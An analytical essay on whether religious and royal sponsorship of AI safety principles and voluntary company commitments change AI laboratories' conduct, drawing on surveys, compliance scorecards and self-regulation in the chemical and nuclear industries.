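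Much of the evidence on papal influence concerns Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'*. Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, surveyed 1,381 American adults before its release and another 1,374 afterwards. They found no general shift in how serious people considered climate change. But opinion was more divided among people who had heard of the encyclical, with liberals more concerned and conservatives less so. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also rated the Pope less credible on climate change.

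Conservative Catholics heard one message about the climate from the Pope and another from their political allies. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, said that he didn't get his economic policy from his bishops or his pope. A believer can resolve such a conflict by changing their mind about the climate, or by deciding that the Pope doesn't know enough about it.

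The surveys don't prove that the encyclical caused the division, because people weren't randomly assigned to hear about it. Conservatives who follow political news closely may have been more likely to hear about it and already more sceptical about climate change.

Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*. They showed a photograph of Francis to a randomly chosen subset of 1,212 American adults. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect extended to Republicans. The result is more encouraging for promoters than Li and colleagues' findings, but participants gave their answers in the same survey that showed them the photograph, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted or changed their behavior.

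The two findings are compatible. The photograph reminded people of a figure many of them like, and no opponent was there to reply. Outside the experiment, Americans heard about the encyclical along with the reactions of politicians and commentators who disliked it. The results may differ because the experiment measured a sponsor's influence before opponents responded and the surveys measured what was left of it afterwards.

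Self-reports suggest that Pope Francis had a modest effect on views about global warming. *The Francis Effect* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) found that 17 percent of Americans and 35 percent of Catholics said the Pope's position had influenced their views. However, people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who already agreed with Francis might answer yes out of approval.

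A scientific sponsor can lose trust too. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design, in an experiment reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted Nature much less than those who read about the design, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. When offered articles about COVID-19, they were also substantially less likely to request Nature's articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's view of either candidate.

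The journal therefore lost readers it might have informed about vaccines and gained almost nothing for the candidate it supported. Its editors nevertheless wrote in 2023 that they would keep endorsing candidates when they thought it necessary. An institution can reasonably accept losing some trust in order to speak out, but Zhang's results suggest the loss can be large.

### What carries over to AI

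These studies give some reason for caution about using sponsors to promote AI safety norms. Sponsors seem better at making people see an issue as moral than at persuading them of facts, so a pope may help convince the public that laboratories owe it some protection without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Sponsors can also lose their own reputations without helping the cause.

A papal statement on AI may meet a less partisan American audience than the 2015 climate encyclical did. Climate change had divided American parties for years before 2015, whereas the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. People who don't yet know their party's position have less reason to discount a pope who disagrees with it. That could change quickly if politicians take opposing sides on AI regulation.

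Nature's case is less comparable because the journal endorsed a candidate in an election, whereas a scientific academy that supports testing before release does not ask anyone to change their vote. Zhang's experiment is more relevant to what could happen if the academy endorsed a politician for favouring testing.

The largest gap in these studies is that none measured how companies respond. They asked members of the public what they believed, but a laboratory's executives have investors, competitors and lawyers to consider. A sponsor could fail to change public opinion and still embarrass six chief executives into accepting a rule, or could get a week of newspaper coverage without delaying any release.

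### Four ways sponsorship can go wrong

Sometimes the audience responds to an endorsement by trusting the sponsor less, as conservative Catholics did with Pope Francis. When this happens, people who learn of the endorsement rate the sponsor as less credible on AI than similar people who haven't heard of it. Researchers could test this cheaply by including a pope or a king in a randomised experiment on endorsements.

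The issue itself can also become partisan, which is different from people losing faith in a sponsor while keeping their views on the issue. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 70 percent of one and 40 percent of the other favour compulsory testing. After a sponsor speaks out, support rises to 80 percent in the first party and falls to 30 percent in the second. Overall support is still 55 percent, so a headline poll shows no change, but the gap between the parties has grown from 30 points to 50. The signs of this problem are a widening gap and politicians who attack the rule by naming its sponsor.

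A third failure occurs when signatories gain prestige from a document without changing their conduct. The most reputable sponsors are the most exposed to this, because a photograph with a pope improves a company's image more than one with an unknown professor. The sign of this failure is that a company mentions the document in speeches and testimony but can't name a product it delayed, a contract it refused or a test it added as a result.

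Finally, the drafters may soften the text until everyone can sign it. Stricter terms tend to reduce support for any norm, but a host adds to the pressure to weaken them because a prominent guest who refuses to sign spoils the ceremony. The softening is clearest when dates, numbers and named duties disappear from one draft to the next. Without drafts, readers can still check whether the final text contains any sentence that a signatory could plainly break.

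Avoiding one of these failures can cause another. Condemning a specific practice gives opponents a reason to question the sponsor's competence, but a sponsor who sticks to what everybody accepts praises companies for doing very little.

### Three AI initiatives

| | Rome Call for AI Ethics | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2020 | May 2026 | December 2026 |
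| Issued by | Pontifical Academy for Life | Pope Leo XIV | Ditchley Foundation, after King Charles convened the first meeting |
| Signed by | The academy, Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency and an Italian minister, with others later | The Pope alone | No published list |
| Form | Six principles | Religious teaching | Ten principles with "practical implications" |
| Outside checks on companies | None | None | None |

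### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, promoted the Rome Call for AI Ethics and presented it on 28 February 2020. The academy's president signed it along with a senior IBM executive, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Italy's minister for innovation and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not among the first signatories. Pope Francis supported the document but didn't sign it.

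Signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Transparency means that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable. Taken strictly, that would rule out large language models, because even their developers can't explain in detail how they arrive at an answer. Microsoft built one into its search engine in 2023 and remained a signatory. The words "in principle" make it hard to call this a breach, which suggests that the commitment was weak from the start.

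The Call's supporters have been most successful at recruiting other religions. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, and representatives of eleven world religions gathered in Hiroshima to support it in July 2024. This makes it harder for non-Catholics to dismiss the Call as a Vatican project. But religious leaders don't train models, so their signatures don't show whether companies have changed.

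The Rome Call for AI Ethics singles out facial recognition as a technology that needs regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after signing it, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed its use. The protests then under way over the police killing of George Floyd explain the timing much better than the Call does. Amazon, which had not been among the first signatories, suspended police use of its own system in the same week.

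The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt set out the main objection to such documents in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), a few months before the Call appeared. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping patients, have long experience of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers had no such shared aim, experience or penalty. The Call's defenders can reply that medicine took centuries to develop its institutions and that a shared statement is a reasonable beginning, but after nearly seven years they should be able to point to decisions that signatories made because they had signed.

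### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the Pope's October remarks

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the signing date as 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. Leo XIV presented the new encyclical in person on 25 May, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended.

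The Vatican had already published a long note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* explains that two Vatican departments issued that note, whereas an encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching. Bishops, Catholic universities and Catholic hospitals therefore have more reason to act on the encyclical. Companies have no corresponding duty, since no laboratory signed it and nobody checks whether laboratories comply.

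The encyclical had no corporate signatories, so Leo didn't have to soften it to keep any company's support. Companies can still benefit from being publicly associated with it. Olah's presence at the launch may reflect real interest in what the Church thinks, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, and it isn't an endorsement of every argument in the encyclical.

On 30 October Leo addressed a group of AI scientists. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, by Catholic World News (2026), reports that he wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight. He also said, much as critics of the Rome Call do, that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

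Leo also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Some researchers would disagree with part of this. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that some AI systems may soon deserve moral consideration and that companies should prepare for this. People who hold that view can still want strict testing before release. Anyone who cites the Pope to promote a testing norm should therefore keep the norm separate from his teaching on personhood, or risk losing supporters over a question the norm doesn't raise.

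Six months is too short to judge the encyclical. *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' right to form associations in 1891, and much of its influence came over the following decades through Catholic trade unions and political parties. If *Magnifica Humanitas* works similarly, the early signs will be organisations acting on it, such as Catholic hospitals writing its demands into their contracts for AI systems. Leo is the first pope from the United States, which might make the American public listen more closely or be quicker to associate him with a political party. Researchers would need surveys from before May 2026 to repeat Li and colleagues' comparison, but they can still run randomised experiments.

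### The Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026, five days after four laboratory leaders endorsed a slower pace of development, King Charles hosted a private summit at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. Representatives of Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part and that the executives made no public commitments.

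Before the meeting, a royal official told reporters that the King would listen and encourage debate without offering his own views, according to Stan's *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (2026). But the King did offer his views. Kelvin Chan's *The king and AI* (2026) quotes him calling the pace of AI development "deeply concerning" and asking whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". A British monarch's value as a host depends on staying out of politics, so such remarks carry some risk if political parties come to disagree over AI regulation.

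The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. Most of the ten headings in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) are very broad. One says that power "should not be unaccountable", another that prudence at the frontier is "common sense", and a third that AI is essential to human progress. Others concern honesty, the environment, work, education and the fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

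The "practical implications" under each heading are more specific. One is that anyone affected by a high-stakes decision on health, justice, education or security in which AI played a part should have a person to appeal to. A critic could show that someone had broken this rule, but it would usually be a hospital, court or school that used the AI system, and only sometimes the laboratory that built the model.

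Ditchley (2026) lists staff from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among its contributors. All six companies, or in DeepMind's case its parent company, had already made stronger promises about the most severe dangers by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which can oblige them not to release a model at all. It would be hard to show that a laboratory had broken Ditchley's principle that prudence is common sense.

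The weak headings don't prove that companies softened an earlier draft. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed stronger wording or who objected to it. Ditchley could answer the question by publishing the drafts, although participants who expected confidentiality might then refuse to attend another meeting.

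It is unclear who has agreed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories. Ditchley describes people who contributed to the text. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that "we welcome" the principles, but a company can welcome a document without promising to follow it. The missing list also removes most of the shame a company might have felt for refusing a royal invitation. Meta isn't among the companies Ditchley names, but Ditchley adds that other major technology companies took part, so nobody can infer that Meta refused.

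*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles as values and limits by which companies and governments can judge their own choices. According to Thesis9, they are voluntary, carry no penalties and have no body to check compliance. Ditchley says it did not intend them as a system of regulation. By contrast, a White House accord with the laboratories already has deadlines for some of its commitments.

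Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, called the text "timely". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed it but said that engineers must now put it into practice by establishing who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring the system as it changes and being ready to intervene. These steps would be far easier to check than the text's headings.

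Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A sceptic might take this to mean that he would rather discuss values than accept rules. ABC News quotes him as saying that safety and security research needs "an order of magnitude more resources and talent". That is a more demanding standard than anything in the ten headings, and Google DeepMind could meet part of it on its own.

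The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles. But according to Thesis9, he cited recent cyberattacks and warnings that AI could undermine encryption as evidence that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Other critics repeated the long-standing complaint that voluntary pledges can't replace enforceable rules.

Nobody can yet know whether the principles will change anything, since Ditchley published them only on 4 December. By November 2027, when Britain will host the G20 summit, there could be several kinds of evidence. Companies might cite the principles to explain a delayed release or a new appeals process, or they might cite them only to argue against a law. Polls could show whether supporters of different British parties have moved apart on AI. A journalist could ask each of the six companies much sooner whether it considers itself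 a signatory and, if so, what it will do differently.

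## Checking whether signatories changed their conduct

A company can sign a safety commitment without changing anything it does, or do everything it promised for other reasons, such as customer demand. Researchers have made several serious attempts to check whether AI companies do what they promised, but they know much less about whether the companies would have done it anyway.

### Four levels of adoption

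A company can sign a commitment, publish a policy for meeting it, carry out the policy, and keep to it even when doing so is against its interests. Each level needs different evidence. The last column of the table shows OpenAI's grades on one promise, to let outsiders test its models.

| Level | Evidence needed | OpenAI on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The company's name on the text, or its own statement that it agreed | Yes |
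| Publishing a policy | A dated document specific enough for a reader to recognise a breach | Partly |
| Carrying it out | Records for particular models, such as test reports and the dates when testers had access | Mostly |
| Keeping to it when it is costly | A case in which following the policy delayed a release or lost a sale, and the company followed it anyway | Not shown |

The last level is the hardest to judge, because a company may go for years without facing a real sacrifice. Until it faces one, the fair grade is "not shown" rather than "failed".

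Companies can fall short between any two levels. xAI published a framework that promised to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an earlier draft of xAI's framework had also included specific danger thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published that August, omitted them. xAI broke no commitment by removing thresholds that were only in a draft, but the timing is a reason to doubt that it would have kept to them.

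### OpenAI's record on outside testing

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test new models for dangers such as helping someone make biological weapons.

OpenAI's published policy is looser. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company promises outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such evaluation is available and feasible. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers lessons from past evaluations and recommends ways to design new ones, so it is closer to advice than to a promise. An outsider would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had breached either document.

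In practice OpenAI has given outsiders a good deal of access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations METR carried out in partnership with developers, including those of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also credits OpenAI with an agreement that let a US government institute test its models directly.

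OpenAI would get a better grade if its outside testing finished earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. This doesn't break the 2023 promise, which concerns public release, but it means staff may use a dangerous model widely before any outsider has finished examining it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain if laboratories agreed, because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument can be judged separately from that interest.

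If OpenAI had postponed a release because outside testers needed more time, that would be good evidence that it keeps its promise under pressure. METR's list doesn't show whether any evaluation delayed a launch. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some recent models, compared with several months before. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. OpenAI did pause training in September 2026, but it was responding to its own security failure and not to anything an outside tester had found.

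### Scores for promises and practice

In its December 2025 evaluation, the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published safety frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because SaferAI held a young industry to the standards of much older ones. But every company also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, which doesn't require decades of experience.

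To look for evidence of what companies did in practice, Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. For each of the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, they searched its own public documents up to the end of that year. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

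The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI led with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only about five months before the search ended.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each with evidence for two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats. These scores probably understate how well companies guard their weights, because a trained model is among a laboratory's most valuable possessions and the laboratory has good reason to protect it without describing how.

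The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of conduct. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public material and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, and then averaged the six results.

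| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI gets a C+ in one passage of the index, but its score is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade. The experts were harshest about plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ in that area. Some also marked down the leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

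### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A company could give evaluators access and then ignore their findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most direct study of this possibility. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, they picked out 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a hazard serious enough to matter under the companies' own safety frameworks.

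Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. They found no adequate response of this kind for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. The study documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

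The 86 percent figure may overstate how many dangers companies left alone, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or fixed it without crediting the evaluator, counts as having given no response. Lawyers may advise against admitting that a product was dangerous, and a detailed description of a fix can help attackers look for a way around it. But quiet repairs would have to be very common to make the result reassuring. Even if companies had secretly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, 77 of the 179 total findings, or 43 percent, would remain unfixed.

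Outside findings also make up a minority of the evidence that companies publish about their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and found that developers had carried out 68 percent of the evaluations internally.

### What the scores can't show

Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company that protects its model weights poorly but describes its protections at length would score higher than one that protects its weights very well but publishes nothing about how. They relied on public documents because the promises were public, but they acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The Future of Life Institute's survey adds some evidence that isn't otherwise public, but the institute can't verify the answers, and it doesn't grade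 the protection of weights because companies disclose so little about it.

Companies can also score highly on a commitment that doesn't apply to them. The highest average score in the White House study, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and they received all four points automatically. Those points added 13 percentage points to their overall scores, equal to Apple's total score.

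A company can earn some points for one good action even if its other conduct works against the same goal. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about this conflict and applied the same lenient rule to every company, because the White House had never defined what protecting children required.

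The choice of criteria also affects the rankings. SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, by 21 percent to 20, because Meta's framework contained firmer promises. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. One of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute itself published. A company could reject that statement and still test its models carefully. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ranking. It disclosed this and published the reasons for every score so that readers can check them.

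Despite these differences, Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places in all three rankings. That is some evidence that the rankings measure something real, but both companies also publish a great deal, and all three rankings reward publishing.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably check what the leading laboratories claim about safety and security. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could help. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns. An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements with one another and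 with company staff. An evaluator who was present when a release date conflicted with a testing plan could report which one the company changed. Public documents rarely include that information.

### Promises that ask for little

Even perfect information about signatories' conduct would not show whether the commitment had changed it. Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties, and by the 1990s many had concluded that governments usually comply even when nobody punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to make, and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. They call a treaty deep if it requires governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. High compliance with a shallow treaty is therefore little evidence that the treaty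 changed what governments did.

In their analogy, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds equally few in both. But her district's orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and they may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues use the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as one of their examples. Most of the emissions cuts came before governments ratified the protocol, and a study they cite found that it largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Governments later made the protocol much stricter, so this criticism applies best to its original terms.

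Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

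The White House commitments carried no penalties, so if this argument is right, companies should have kept the easy promises and neglected the demanding ones. The scores fit that prediction fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which does not attract customers. But vague wording could also explain some of the low scores. The White House text was unclear, and the scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised blamed most treaty violations on unclear terms and a lack of capacity.

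The same promise can require much more change from one company than from another, depending on what each was already doing. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would use outside testers. Its good record of keeping that promise is therefore weak evidence that the promise changed its conduct.

This may also be why early signers did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. Attributing the difference to early signing would be a selection error, because it would mistake a difference in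 the kind of company that signed for an effect of signing.

### Evidence that a commitment caused a change

Political scientists have argued over how to correct this error in studies of an International Monetary Fund rule. Countries that accept Article VIII of the fund's agreement promise not to restrict certain international payments, such as those for imports. In 2000, Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In a 2005 reply, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein examined whether countries complied because of the promise or the conditions that had led them to sign, and lowered the estimate to 13 points.

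Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, showed that much of the reduction in the estimated effect came from other statistical choices, such as how to account for the passage of time. When they compared signatories with non-signatories in similar circumstances, they found an effect close to the original estimate. They also pointed out that a commitment can be useful even if it attracts those already willing to comply, because it can make backing out later harder for them.

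For AI companies, the simplest improvement would be to add a score from before they signed. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, but a researcher could apply the same 30 indicators to archived documents from before July 2023. A sudden rise after signing would suggest that the commitment mattered, whereas steady improvement that began a year earlier would not. Even a sudden rise would be ambiguous, because the public became much more worried about AI in 2023 and President Biden ordered the largest developers to report test results that October.

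A comparison group helps separate the effect of the commitment from the effects of everything else that happened at the time. Suppose signatories let outsiders test 40 percent of their new models before signing and 70 percent afterwards, while similar companies that didn't sign went from 30 to 50 percent over the same period. The signatories improved by 30 percentage points and the others by 20, so the best estimate of the commitment's effect is 10 points. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the commitment, which is more believable if they had been improving at the same rate beforehand.

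Few non-signatories are similar enough to compare with the signatories, since nearly all the leading American laboratories signed and most of the non-signatories with advanced models are Chinese companies subject to different laws. Apple signed late, which allows a year of comparison, but it is only one company and its business is unusual. Researchers could instead compare practices within each company. If a laboratory expanded the tests it had promised much more than equally useful tests it hadn't promised, neither public concern nor a bigger budget would easily explain the difference.

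Internal records could settle individual cases. An email postponing a launch because the company had promised outside testing would be strong evidence that the promise changed its conduct, especially if a rival was about to release a competing model. Wang and colleagues recommend a milder form of disclosure, in which companies report what they did for each commitment, for instance six months after making it. These reports would be more useful if companies also identified which actions they were already taking before they made the commitment.

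For newer pledges, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety, researchers can still record a baseline. If they soon document which shutdown mechanisms each signatory already had, later researchers can determine which ones the signatory added.

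## Preventing empty membership and capture

A safety commitment can fail even if every laboratory signs it. Membership is empty when companies take credit for belonging but don't change their conduct. Capture occurs when companies control a rule's content or enforcement for their own benefit, so that even perfect compliance does the public little good. Inspections and penalties can prevent empty membership, but they don't help against capture if the companies wrote the rule to suit themselves.

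Companies in other industries have regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Chemical makers and the UN Global Compact

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. Canadian producers responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow ten principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They reported on their own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes, but it had not done so when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

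*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government. It compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business between 1987 and 1996. Members polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the programme began. Because emissions were falling across the industry, the association could truthfully report that its members were getting cleaner, and only the comparison with non-members showed that they were improving more slowly.

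Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied the same programme and estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership made accidents about 69 percent less likely. A likely reason is that an explosion harms a company's own workers and plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A scheme without penalties may therefore work where members need advice more than pressure. Among AI norms, protecting model weights from theft resembles preventing explosions, because the laboratory would bear much of the loss. Preventing strangers from misusing a model is closer to controlling pollution, because the harm would fall mostly on others.

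The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, has a much broader membership. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive that endorses principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. It must then publish a yearly report on its progress. The UN has removed thousands of companies for failing to report, but a company that reports on time can stay even if its conduct does not improve.

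In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash followed nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members of the UN Global Compact did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental parts of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. The UN designed the Compact as a place to learn, not as a regulator, but customers who see the UN's name in a company's brochure may not know the difference.

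### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from their reasoning that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so even the safest operators had a stake in how the others ran their plants.

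Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of specialists, many borrowed from other operators, to each plant for about two weeks. The team watches people work and then grades the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but its president has presented them to a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades in setting premiums and requires operators to belong to INPO.

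Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints about management to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the commission, because an operator that ignored its peers might then face an agency that could shut it down.

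Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by 1990. INPO can't take all the credit, because the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and plants earn more money when they shut down less often. King and Lenox compared members with non-members in the chemical industry, but nobody can do the same for INPO because every nuclear operator joined. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

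### Why members complied in one industry and not another

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | UN Global Compact | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Members report on themselves | Members report on themselves | Visiting specialists |
| Penalty for bad conduct | None in practice | None in practice | Embarrassment before peers, higher insurance premiums |
| Expulsion | Possible but unused | For failing to report | Possible, and would put insurance at risk |
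| Regulator behind the scheme | Enforced pollution law but not the codes | None | Could close a plant |
| Harm to other members from one failure | Large after a disaster, small for routine pollution | Usually small | Large |

INPO had all these advantages at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The table also leaves out the advantage that most American electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies that could pass approved costs on to their customers. They could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, which is much harder for AI laboratories.

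A membership scheme needs both inspections and penalties to deter cheating. Suppose membership brings a company $50 million a year in goodwill, and following the rules costs $30 million. An honest member gains $20 million, but a member that ignores the rules gains the full $50 million if nobody checks. If the scheme expels cheats and they lose the goodwill, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of catching a cheat is above 60 percent. Adding a $100 million fine lowers that threshold to 20 percent.

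A company facing $60 million in compliance costs would join a scheme that nobody policed and stay out of a strict one. Organisers who want a long list of members therefore have a reason to avoid enforcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations didn't have to choose between membership and enforcement, because a company that needed insurance could hardly stay out.

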